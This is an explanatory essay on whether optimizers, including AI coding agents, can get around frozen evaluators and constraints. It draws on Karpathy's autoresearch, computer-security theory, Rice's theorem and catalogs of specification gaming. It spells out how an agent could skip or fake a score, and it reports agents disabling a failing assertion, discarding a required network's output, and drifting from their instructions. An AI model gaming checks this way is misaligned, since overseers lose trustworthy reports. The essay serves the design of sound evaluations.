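# Can an optimizer get around constraints it is not allowed to edit?

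## Frozen parts, optimizers and equivalent routes

An optimizer is any process that generates candidates and keeps those that score best. Examples include evolutionary algorithms, neural network training, and an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) that repeatedly rewrites a piece of code and keeps the faster versions. An optimizer's search space is the set of candidates it can produce.

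People who set up such a process usually freeze some parts, meaning that the optimizer is not allowed to edit them. A frozen part might be the test that determines the score, a safety check, or a block of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Designers usually freeze a part to prevent some unwanted result, rather than to preserve the part for its own sake. For example, they freeze a scoring script because doing so seems to prevent a program from getting a high score without doing the work.

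The freeze is a structural constraint, meaning a rule about what a system is made of: its text, its parts, its permitted edits or its permissions. The aim behind it is a behavioural constraint, a rule about what a system does, however it is built. A system can obey one and break the other, because different structures can produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone bans the multiplication sign from a program to stop it from tripling whole numbers. The program 3 × n breaks the rule, but n + n + n obeys it and returns the same number every time. Programs that are built differently but give the same output on every input are functionally equivalent. A structural constraint can forbid one program and permit an equivalent one, which a behavioural constraint cannot do.

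Selection by score ignores the form of a solution. If tripling n scores well and the multiplication sign is off limits, a search that can use addition may well arrive at n + n + n without any intention to cheat. A route is a permitted sequence of changes or actions that leads to the behaviour the designer meant to prevent. How well a freeze works in practice depends on whether it removes all the routes or only the most obvious one.

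### The autoresearch loop

A simple running example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small piece of software that gives an AI agent a working setup for training a small language model and lets it experiment overnight without supervision. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the whole model and its training procedure, and can change anything in it. The human writes `program.md`, a page of plain-language instructions for the agent. The frozen part is a third file, `prepare.py`, which Karpathy marks "do not modify". It downloads the data, builds the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), sets constants such as the time limit, and contains the function that computes the score.

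The agent changes `train.py`, trains a model for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. That comes to about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode text held back from training, and lower is better. Low, in *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reading of the code, gives the calculation:

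bits per byte = (total cross-entropy in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the text, and dividing by ln 2 converts it from natural-logarithm units, called nats, to bits. Dividing by the number of bytes prevents anyone from improving the score just by changing how the tokenizer splits the text. A score per token would shift with such a change even if the model predicted no better.

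First Break AI's *Autoresearch* (2026), a tutorial on the design, explains that an agent able to edit `prepare.py` could swap in an easier dataset, alter the calculation, or reduce the amount of data. Freezing the file is meant to prevent this. The fixed time limit serves a similar purpose. Karpathy says it keeps runs comparable, since a model trained for an hour would beat one trained for five minutes whether or not the new code was any good.

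Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapts the loop to economic forecasting and presents it as a short algorithm. The loop first scores a starting script τ₀ and records it as the best so far. At attempt k, the agent sees the log of earlier attempts and proposes a script τₖ. The evaluator S computes a score S(τₖ; D) on fixed data D. If that score beats the best so far, τₖ becomes the new best; otherwise, the agent returns to the previous best. The loop logs the attempt in both cases. S and D are frozen, and the search space is every script τ the agent could write.

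S is outside τ on paper, but the separation is less clean in Karpathy's code. As Low describes it, `train.py` imports the time limit from `prepare.py` and stops the run itself once the elapsed time passes that limit. `train.py` also calls the scoring function and prints the result. The agent may therefore rewrite the code that uses the frozen part. It could delete the time check, or print a falsely good score instead of calling the scoring function, without changing `prepare.py`.

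The instructions in *autoresearch (Apple Silicon)*, a port of the project to Apple computers, describe the remaining steps. The agent sends all of the training script's output to a log file, finds the line that begins with the name of the score, and reads the number. The agent itself then uses that number, which an editable script printed, to decide whether to keep the change or reset it.

In Shin's version, the frozen evaluator starts first and calls the editable script, rather than the script calling the evaluator. The evaluator feeds the script only past data and computes the forecast error itself, so the agent cannot remove the evaluator call by rewriting the script. However, the agent still reads the score from a log and keeps or discards changes itself.

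### Three requirements from 1972

Computer security faced a similar problem half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on machines shared by people with different security clearances. The usual defence was a barrier around the whole system, but Anderson's panel worried about users with legitimate access who could write programs to subvert the operating system from inside. An optimizer that can edit half of a system is in much the same position. It need not be malicious, since a search that rewards high scores will favour a subversion that raises them.

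The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for it.

1. Nobody can tamper with the check.
2. Every access goes through the check, without exception.
3. The check is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

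The check must be tamper-proof because it protects nothing if an intruder can alter it. It must also apply to every program. If it doesn't cover some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The check itself must be small enough to verify so that people can know it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

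Anderson applies these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked memory access with a register that confined each user's program to its own area. But to read or write files, a program had to call on the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran in a state that suspended the memory check. That breaks the second requirement. If the supervisor itself is counted as the check, then the check runs to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, which breaks the third. For the first requirement, Anderson points to the number of successful break-ins.

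By the same test, autoresearch's rule against editing `prepare.py` addresses only the first requirement. An agent could obey it and still skip the evaluator. Under Anderson's reasoning about lapses, `train.py` is also part of the security apparatus because it determines whether the evaluator runs. But `train.py` is the one file the agent is free to rewrite. Karpathy deliberately keeps the repository small, so a person could verify `prepare.py` in an afternoon, but verifying the whole apparatus would mean starting again after every experiment, a hundred times a night.

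An evaluator also differs from a reference monitor in that a monitor's refusal stops the access, while an evaluator only produces a number that another part of the system has to act on. A part can therefore run every time and still have no effect. Ubirata Online (2026) relays a case from the project's discussion pages in which an agent was asked to train a neural network for the board game Gomoku but wrote a conventional search engine instead. When the researcher added a probe to confirm that the network ran, the agent called the network once and discarded its output. The account is second-hand, but the trick is simple enough to take seriously.

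So "can the optimizer get around the freeze?" breaks up into three questions:

- Is the frozen part unchanged?
- Is it still consulted, every time it matters?
- Does it settle the outcome, or can something under the optimizer's control, such as the inputs it receives or the code that reads its result, settle it instead?

A no to any of them leaves a route open. Most talk about frozen evaluators deals with the first and stops.

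### Locks and instructions

"The agent cannot edit this file" can mean two things. It may mean that the write is impossible, because the operating system blocks it or the file is on a machine the agent can't reach. Or it may mean only that someone has told the agent not to edit the file.

Karpathy freezes `prepare.py` only by instruction. None of his setup steps removes write access to the file, and he advises users to start their coding agent and "disable all permissions", by which he presumably means the prompts that make an agent ask before it acts. The Apple port includes changing `prepare.py` in a list of things the agent "CANNOT do", next to installing new packages. It calls the file "read-only", but this is also just an instruction, not the operating system restriction the term normally refers to. Low searched the code for a mechanism to keep the agent from cheating and found none.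 Nothing prevents the agent from removing the time limit or hacking the scoring function.

The instruction not to edit `prepare.py` doesn't lock the file, and even if the file were locked, `train.py` could still print anything. Commentary on the project often treats the instruction as a lock. First Break AI, for example, says the agent "cannot game the evaluation" because `prepare.py` is untouchable. Shin's paper could be misread in the same way because it uses the term "immutable evaluator", but the instructions Shin gave the agent describe the file as a fixed harness and add "Do not modify."

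Shin does not rely on the word, however. Shin warns that written instructions do not bind an agent as executable code does, and the paper's experiments include an example. The agent had to find a better way to tune a particular statistical method for merging 23 forecasters' predictions of euro area growth into one forecast. Its instructions told it not to combine that method with others. All three runs drifted away from plain tuning as gains got harder to find, and one ended up blending in a second method. The example is not clear-cut, because the same instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Still, agents can be expected to drift in this way when an instruction conflicts with improving the score. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn likewise concludes from his own automated research that a natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard but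 cannot enforce it.

Detection is a middle option between locking a file and instructing the agent not to edit it. Shin notes that a program can detect any edit outside the permitted file and count that attempt as a failure. The program could do this by comparing `prepare.py` with a stored copy before each run. The agent could still edit `prepare.py` but would gain nothing from it, as long as it cannot also edit the stored copy or the comparison code.

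The distinction between search space and permitted edits matters less for simpler optimizers. An evolutionary algorithm that mutates only one file cannot change any other, so the two coincide. For an agent with a command line, however, the search space includes everything the command line can do, directly or indirectly. A sentence in `program.md` can make the agent less likely to try some of those actions, but it does not remove them from the search space.

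### Routes that exist and routes that get found

Low found nothing in autoresearch's code to stop the agent from cheating, but concludes that the prompt was enough anyway, "at least for this setup and using claude". Both claims can be true, because a route around a constraint can exist without a given optimizer finding it and taking it.

Whether a route around a constraint exists depends only on the search space. One working example proves that it does, whereas proving that no route exists requires an argument covering every candidate the optimizer could produce. Whether the optimizer finds a route also depends on the type of optimizer, its starting point, the number of attempts and the feedback it gets. For example, the keep-or-discard rule rejects any change that makes the score worse, so an optimizer that makes one small mutation at a time will struggle to find a two-step route if the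 first step worsens the score. An agent that can make both steps in a single edit doesn't have this difficulty with the same route.

Anderson made this distinction about "tiger teams", specialists who tested systems by trying to break into them. A successful break-in proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown, because the result depends so heavily on the team's skill and experience. (At the time of writing, Anderson knew of no tiger team that had failed.) Similarly, if an optimizer runs all night without getting around a freeze, we still don't know whether the freeze is secure.

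Repeating the run helps less than one might hope, because each run can arrive at a different method. Shin ran the forecasting search three times, with the same files, the same starting script and a budget of roughly 200 experiments each. One run picked forecasters that a statistical filter selected consistently and weighted them by recent accuracy. Another ranked the forecasters by their past errors and then corrected for the latest miss. The third stayed closest to the original method and added the blend. Nothing suggests that a fourth run would have repeated any of these results.

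How much this matters depends on what the freeze is for. If the goal is to prevent a familiar model from cheating during one overnight run, researchers can reasonably consider only the routes that model tends to find. But if they plan to keep the same evaluator while the agents it evaluates improve, they need to know which routes exist, because a better agent may find one that earlier agents missed.

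## Write the constraint twice, as a rule about form and as a rule about behaviour

In autoresearch, the agent may not edit `prepare.py`. The structural version of this rule is that `prepare.py` is byte-for-byte identical before and after every experiment. A behavioural version might be that each change is kept or discarded based on the score the original function gives the newly trained model, and that training took no more than five minutes.

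A program can check the structural version in milliseconds by comparing two files, without running either, and it always gets a clear answer. The behavioural version is closer to what the researcher cares about, since it also rules out a deleted time check or a faked score. But checking it means saving the trained model, scoring it again somewhere the agent can't reach, and timing the training with a clock the agent can't change. A model that trained on the held-out text would also satisfy the behavioural version, because behavioural constraints cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down.

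Writing both versions lets a designer compare which candidates each one allows. F is the set of candidates that obey the structural version, and B is the set that obey the behavioural version. Routes lead to candidates in F but outside B, such as a script that prints a false score. Candidates in B but outside F are harmless changes that the freeze still forbids, such as fixing a typo in a comment in `prepare.py`. Ideally F and B would be the same set, but for most behaviours of ordinary programs they can't be.

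### Rice's theorem and the padding lemma

Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs compute, not how they are written. Such a property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Returns triple its input" and "never returns 7" are both nontrivial. The theorem states that for any nontrivial property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has it. The lecture notes *Computability theory* describe this as the impossibility of deciding "what a program does based on what its code is".

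One proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program p ever stops when run on an input x. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every p and x. Now suppose we have a perfect checker for some nontrivial property.

1. Consider a program that runs forever on every input. Assume it lacks the property. (If it has the property, swap "has" and "lacks" in what follows.)
2. Pick a program g that has the property.
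3. For any p and x, write a new program q. Given an input y, q first runs p on x and throws away the result. Then it runs g on y and returns g's answer.
4. If p stops on x, then q computes exactly what g computes, so q has the property. If p never stops on x, q never gets past its first step, so q lacks the property.
5. The checker's verdict on q therefore reveals whether p stops on x. Since no algorithm can reveal that in every case, the checker cannot exist.

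LessWrong's entry *Rice's theorem* sketches another proof, based on a lemma about self-reference, that is closer to the case of an optimizer facing a check. A program can obtain its own text, run the supposed checker on it, and then do the opposite of the verdict, so whatever the checker returns for that program is wrong.

By the padding lemma, every computable function has infinitely many programs. If you add a line with no effect to a program, you get a longer program that computes the same function, and you can repeat this forever. A finite list of banned texts therefore still allows infinitely many programs with the banned behaviour.

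A designer could ban patterns instead of texts, for example by stripping out do-nothing lines before comparing programs. One pattern can cover infinitely many programs, so the padding lemma alone doesn't show that such a ban fails, but Rice's theorem does. If an algorithm applied the ban and erred on only finitely many programs, adding a list of those exceptions would make it a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. So any ban that an algorithm can apply errs on infinitely many programs, either by missing programs with the behaviour or by forbidding harmless ones. Adding each newly discovered trick to the ban won't eliminate these errors.

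Rules such as "keep only changes that improve the program" have the same problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that improvement is undecidable in general for self-modifying programs. They note that existing self-improving systems have given up on proof and rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

A search can confirm some behaviours but never rule them out. For example, we can test whether a program ever returns anything by running it on all inputs in parallel, giving each a little time in turn. This procedure eventually finds an output if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. A search for forbidden behaviour can have the same limitation, as with the break-in tests that Anderson described.

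### Where a perfect check is possible

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. It also assumes a general-purpose language, unlimited possible inputs, and a property that doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run. When one of these assumptions fails, a perfect checker may exist.

A function that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, so if it always stops, a test can try all of them. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try one by one. A perfect check still exists in principle, but it needs a cleverer method.

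Limits on running time help in a similar way. To learn whether a program prints a certain word within its first thousand steps on a given input, we can run it for a thousand steps. We can even check this for all inputs, because a program that reads one symbol per step can read at most a thousand symbols of its input, which leaves a finite (though enormous) number of cases. If the limit grows with the length of the input, the problem generally comes back.

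The third exception is a restricted language. Suppose programs may contain only the input n, whole-number constants, addition and multiplication, with no loops. Then every program is a polynomial, and a checker can multiply it out and compare coefficients. Both 3 × n and n + n + n reduce to 3n, so the checker can enforce "no program may triple its input" perfectly. For some restricted languages, tools can even prove that no permitted program meets a given specification, which is called an unrealizability proof. But the restriction also rules out most of the programs one might want from the optimizer. Nobody can write a neural network's training loop as a polynomial, and the `train.py` that Karpathy's agent edits is ordinary Python.

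### What a monitor can enforce

Another approach is to skip the prediction, let the program run, and stop it when it is about to break the rule. Whether that can work depends on the distinction between safety and liveness, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes. The paper treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

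A safety property is one on which something bad never happens. If an execution σ violates a safety property P, there is an identifiable point at which the damage becomes irreparable:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ. With a liveness property, something good eventually happens, and no partial execution is beyond hope:

for every partial execution α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

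"Training never writes to `prepare.py`" is a safety property, while "Training eventually finishes" is a liveness property, because a run that is still going after a week might finish tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution that is in P or outside S. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some partial execution had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. A designer can therefore split any rule about individual executions into a part specifying what must never happen and a part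 specifying what must eventually happen.

A monitor can enforce only the safety part. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyses mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it before a violation, such as firewalls and Anderson's reference monitors. Such a mechanism can use only the steps taken so far. It must judge each run separately and reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It also can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program might stop before then. Schneider shows that any rule enforceable under these conditions is a safety property.

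The converse is false, because monitors can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Missing the deadline is an identifiable bad event, but a monitor can't prevent it, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing. Similarly, a monitor could guarantee that autoresearch's training never runs longer than five minutes by killing it at that point, but it couldn't guarantee a score within five minutes, because killing the script doesn't produce one.

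Schneider specifies enforceable rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a set of permitted transitions. Before the program takes a step, the monitor looks for a transition that matches it. If there is one, the step goes ahead and the automaton moves to its next state. If there is none, the monitor terminates the program. Schneider's simplest example stops a program from sending messages once it has read a file:

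| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Move to "File read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Terminate | Stay |

Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, does some arithmetic and tries to send another message. The monitor allows the first three steps. The "File read" state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program before the second message leaves, regardless of how the code is written.

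A similar automaton would suit autoresearch. Any edit to `train.py` would move the automaton to an "unscored" state, and a run of the frozen evaluator would move it to "scored". Only the "scored" state would have a transition for keeping a change.

Schneider warns that the automaton captures the intended rule only if the label "sends a message" covers every way of sending one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". So the designer still has to compile a list, though of actions instead of program texts. That list can be short if the program can affect the outside world only through a few operating system calls. The program must also be unable to write to the automaton's own state, which is Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement again.

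### Rules that no single run can reveal

Some rules concern the relation between runs of a system. The standard example is noninterference, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes as the rule that commands from users with high security clearances must have no effect on what users with low clearances observe. One run is not enough to show whether a system obeys this rule, because that depends on what the low-clearance users would have observed in another run without those commands.

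A comparable rule for an optimizer is that the answer key must not affect a model's answers. A log full of correct answers looks the same whether the model worked them out or read the key. But somebody could run the model twice, changing the key and keeping everything else the same, including any random numbers. If the answers differ, the key affected them.

Clarkson and Schneider call these rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, so it applies to all of a system's possible executions together. A limit on average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Finkbeiner (2025) adds robustness requirements in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*.

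Optimization can break a hyperproperty just by removing possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that chooses unpredictably whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Removing the first two options leaves a system that always outputs the secret. Every run of the new system was already possible in the old one, yet the new system breaks the rule. An ordinary property can't fail like this, because removing runs never adds a bad one. An optimizer that deletes seemingly unnecessary choices from a program could therefore introduce a leak without adding any new runs.

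According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce some stricter rule that implies the absence of leaks. The two-state automaton above, for example, stops a program from sending anything after it reads a file. This prevents the program from sending what it read, but also blocks every harmless message after the read.

### Structural rules with a soundness theorem

The same trade can make a structural constraint trustworthy. A soundness theorem proves that everything that passes a structural check also has a stated behaviour, so F lies entirely inside B. As long as the check stays in force, an optimizer cannot find a permitted candidate that lacks this behaviour, however well it searches.

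Type systems are the most familiar case. A type checker reads a program's text and assigns each expression a type, such as number or string. If the type system is sound, a theorem guarantees that a program which passes will never try to multiply a string by a number, for instance. The checker doesn't need to run the program or predict what it will compute.

The check also rejects some good programs. Suppose x is a whole number, and a program uses 5 if x² ≥ 0 and the word "five" otherwise, then doubles the result. Squares are never negative, so the program always doubles 5 and runs without error. A simple type checker still rejects it because the two branches have different types. Adding a rule about squares to the checker could fix this case, but by the argument from Rice's theorem above, a sound check for a nontrivial behaviour of general-purpose programs always rejects infinitely many good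 ones.

Proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, moves some of that burden to the program's author. As Schneider describes it, the program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy, which a machine can check before the program runs. If the proof is correct, the program needs no monitor. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle, because the checker only has to follow the proof line by line. The author has to find the proof, and a program that obeys the policy is rejected if its author can't find one. In the original version people wrote the proofs by hand, but for certain policies a compiler can generate them from programs in type-safe languages. Researchers have since proved comparable theorems about whole operating system kernels.

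### Three systems from 2026

Current systems that let AI agents edit code use both kinds of rule. *MEGA* (Lee, Lee and Yoo, 2026) describes one in which agents improve the prompts and code of other agents. An agent that tunes a system on a fixed set of questions can raise the score by storing the answers. MEGA therefore limits code changes to general repairs, such as parsing data, handling missing values and recovering from errors. It bans lookup tables from inputs to outputs, text patterns that match specific answer formats, and branches for particular types of question. A reviewing agent enforces the ban by examining the code and running trials before each evaluation.

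These are bans on form, and it's easy to think of equivalents they don't cover. The optimizer may still edit prompts, and a prompt full of worked examples can serve as a lookup table. MEGA also has a behavioural check, which tracks the gap between accuracy on the training questions and accuracy on separate validation questions. Memorised answers should widen that gap wherever they are stored. But when the gap gets too large, MEGA forbids code changes for a while and permits only prompt changes, so the optimizer can still put memorised answers in prompts. Lee and colleagues report results for the whole system, so it's hard to tell how much the ban contributes.

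*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts how an optimizer may edit a harness, the code that decides when an agent calls its language model and tools. After a batch of failed tasks, the optimizer may change only the entry function and the functions that ran during those failures. It may add helper functions, within a limit on the total number of functions changed or added. It may not delete existing functions or write expected answers into the code. The pre-evaluation checks listed in the paper cover the permitted functions and the edit limit, but not whether the code contains expected answers.

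Limiting edits this way keeps each search small, but it doesn't preserve what the untouched functions do for the system. The entry function is always editable, so a new version could stop calling an untouched function and call a new helper instead. A behavioural rule catches some of these cases. The optimizer periodically runs the harness on held-out tasks and undoes everything since the last accepted version if the success rate has fallen. Removing this rollback lowered final success in the experiments, as did removing the limits on where edits may go. But the success rate is an average, so a harness that gains two tasks and loses one still passes.

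*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) puts almost no limits on the form of new code. The agent receives a function f and must produce a faster function f′ along with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. It writes both in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and Lean's kernel (the small core that checks proofs) must accept the proof. The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one and risk leaving something out. Ye and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because agents learn to pass tests without preserving behaviour. They cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs one optimization system had accepted.

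Agents found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. One of the originals found the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every combination, which takes about 2ⁿ steps on an increasing list of n numbers. The agent replaced this with a table that needs about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster on the test inputs. A rule about form strict enough to guarantee correctness would probably have forbidden a rewrite this drastic. On 17 real applications translated into Lean, the gains were smaller. Proved rewrites sped up 47 of 51 usage scenarios, by an average of 12% across all of them.

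Even this behavioural constraint depends on a few structural ones. The checker puts the agent's work into a fresh copy of the repository, where all the existing code must remain byte-identical, so the agent can't alter f to match f′. The proof may use only three standard axioms, which prevents the agent from assuming the conclusion. The agent may not attach different compiled code to the function it proved things about, or redefine what "equal" means for the data involved. Each rule blocks a way around the proof. The rules are manageable because they protect one small checker, whereas a ban on bad programs would have to anticipate every bad program.

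Equality of outputs leaves out a good deal:

- The proof says nothing about running time, which the researchers measure separately. A rewrite could be equal and slower, or its timing could reveal a secret that its output does not.
- The study excludes functions that read files, use the network or call code from outside Lean.
- The proof covers the program as Lean's logic defines it, so the compiler and runtime have to be trusted to preserve that meaning.
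- f′ inherits every bug in f. For the applications, f is itself a translation, and across the 40 programs that the team translated, the Lean versions passed about 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

Like any sound check, this one also rejects some good programs. A rewrite may be fast and correct but too hard to prove within the agent's budget, and a failed proof doesn't show whether the rewrite or the proof was wrong. Requiring equality can also be stricter than necessary, for instance when users of a function would tolerate a small rounding difference. Ye and colleagues suggest proving a looser relation in such cases, but warn that if it is too loose, the agent can drop behaviour that other code relies on.

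This method suits tasks where behaviour should stay the same while speed improves. It can't replace autoresearch's evaluator, because autoresearch's agent is supposed to change what the model does. A designer could still require identical behaviour from the parts that shouldn't change, such as the code that measures and reports the score.

| | Structural constraint | Behavioural constraint |
|---|---|---|
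| Checkability | A program can usually check it from the text, before anything runs. | No general check exists. Monitors can enforce many safety properties, comparing runs can expose some violations of hyperproperties, and proofs work for individual programs. |
| Coverage | Only the forms it names, unless a soundness theorem links them to a behaviour. | Every way of writing the program, but only the behaviour it describes. |
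| Cost | Cheap to apply, but it forbids some harmless candidates. | Extra runs, interrupted runs or proofs. Demanding proofs also excludes good candidates that nobody manages to prove. |
| Typical failure | The optimizer finds an equivalent program in a permitted form. | The rule omits an effect that matters, such as running time, or the tests cover too few inputs. |

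## Check the record of how similar constraints have failed

Once a designer has written a constraint both ways, an easy way to look for routes around it is to read about constraints that failed elsewhere. Many of these failures are specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. Recorded examples go back to the 1980s.

### The catalogs

The best-known list is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started in 2018. She merged several existing lists, rewrote the summaries in a common format, and added a form for submitting new cases. She leaves out results that are surprising but don't defeat anyone's purpose. The list began with 30 entries and had about 60 when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discussed the causes of such behaviour. An undated copy, *Specification Gaming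 Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. The live version has since gained cases involving language models and is probably longer now.

The other large collection is a paper, so its size is fixed. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They received 90 submissions, published 32 anecdotes, and made the contributors co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some of the 32 describe good solutions that nobody expected or results that resemble biology, rather than gaming. The two collections overlap, since the copied spreadsheet credits 14 of its 62 entries to Lehman and colleagues, and at least three more cases appear in both.

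Neither collection focuses on language-model agents. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a search through logs of past tests of such agents at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST.

### Four things that can happen to a rule

For checking a freeze, it helps to sort cases by what happened to the rule:

- The optimizer edited the rule, or something the rule depends on.
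- The rule stayed intact but received misleading inputs.
- The optimizer met the rule's wording in an unintended way.
- The effect came through a channel the designer had not modelled.

Here are ten cases sorted this way. The Lego block and the robot hand come from Krakovna and colleagues, the radio from the spreadsheet, the assertion from CAISI, and the other six from Lehman and colleagues.

| What happened to the rule | What the designers fixed | What the search found |
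|---|---|---|
| Edited | A program's output had to match answers stored in text files. | One candidate deleted the files, after which the comparison gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. |
| Edited | A software library contained an assertion, a check that stops the program if something is wrong. | An agent asked to fix the bug behind a failing assertion disabled the assertion instead. |
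| Misleading inputs | A person watched through a camera and judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object. | The hand hovered between the camera and the object. |
| Misleading inputs | A test removed digital organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents. | Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test. |
| Wording | A robot earned reward for the height of a red Lego block's bottom face, which was supposed to make it stack the block on a blue one. | The robot flipped the red block over. |
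| Wording | A simulated creature's jumping score was the height reached by whichever block started lowest. | Creatures shaped like long poles fell over head first and swung their feet into the air. |
| Unmodelled channel | Experimenters disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open and close. | The arm hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open, and then held the box. |
| Unmodelled channel | Programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. | One program moved so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. |
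| Unmodelled channel | An oscillator had to be built from ten transistors and no capacitors. | Some circuits picked up radio signals from nearby computers. |
| Unmodelled channel | A circuit had to fit in 100 cells of a chip. | Some cells affected the output without any wired path to it. |

The four kinds of failure can overlap. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a program for braking aircraft applied a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score. That could count as a misleading input or an unmodelled channel, but a designer who asks about all four kinds will find it either way.

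The experimenter had already revised the score for the jumping creatures once. The first version measured how high a creature's centre of gravity rose, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. The experimenter reworded it to rule out towers, but the new version allowed the falling poles.

Only a few of the older cases involve edits. The deleted answer files are the clearest example in the copied spreadsheet. Such cases are probably rare because most of the optimizers the spreadsheet covers could not write to files. Agents with a command line usually can, so a designer who judged the danger of edits from the older cases would underestimate it.

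A designer can use the catalogs as a checklist by finding cases in which the frozen part did the same job, even in a very different field, and turning each one into a question. For autoresearch, the case of the deleted answer files raises the question of whether `train.py` could alter the validation text that `prepare.py` has downloaded. Program-repair searches with a limit on processor time produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time, so a designer could also ask what the five-minute limit leaves out. The robot hand case resembles an agent's score log because in both the candidate controls what the judge sees. Each question then needs a test on the actual system.

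### The oscillator that was a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm could connect ten transistors in any combination through a board of programmable switches. It built each candidate circuit on the real board and measured the output.

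The list of components, the measuring equipment and the scoring formula were all fixed. The formula was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest readings, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target of 25,000 Hz.

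The term *a* rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell added it because transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to improve on. The 60 Hz threshold was meant to exclude mains hum, the 50 Hz signal from British electrical wiring, so Layzell had already thought of one outside signal that could distort the score.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds the measurement took. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open switch. An open switch connects nothing on a circuit diagram, but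 its very high resistance gave the circuit the sensitive input a radio needs.

No circuit gained a capacitor or an eleventh transistor, so the restriction on components held. But it didn't cover the board, the switches or anything else in the room. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when it was unplugged. So an instrument meant only to observe a candidate can become part of how the candidate works.

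Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because the simulation's programmer decides in advance which signals exist. Running an optimizer in simulation would therefore close off unmodelled channels such as radio waves, but the optimizer could still exploit flaws in the simulator. In Lehman and colleagues' collection, simulated swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's approximate, step-by-step calculation of motion.

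### The chip with cells that should not have mattered

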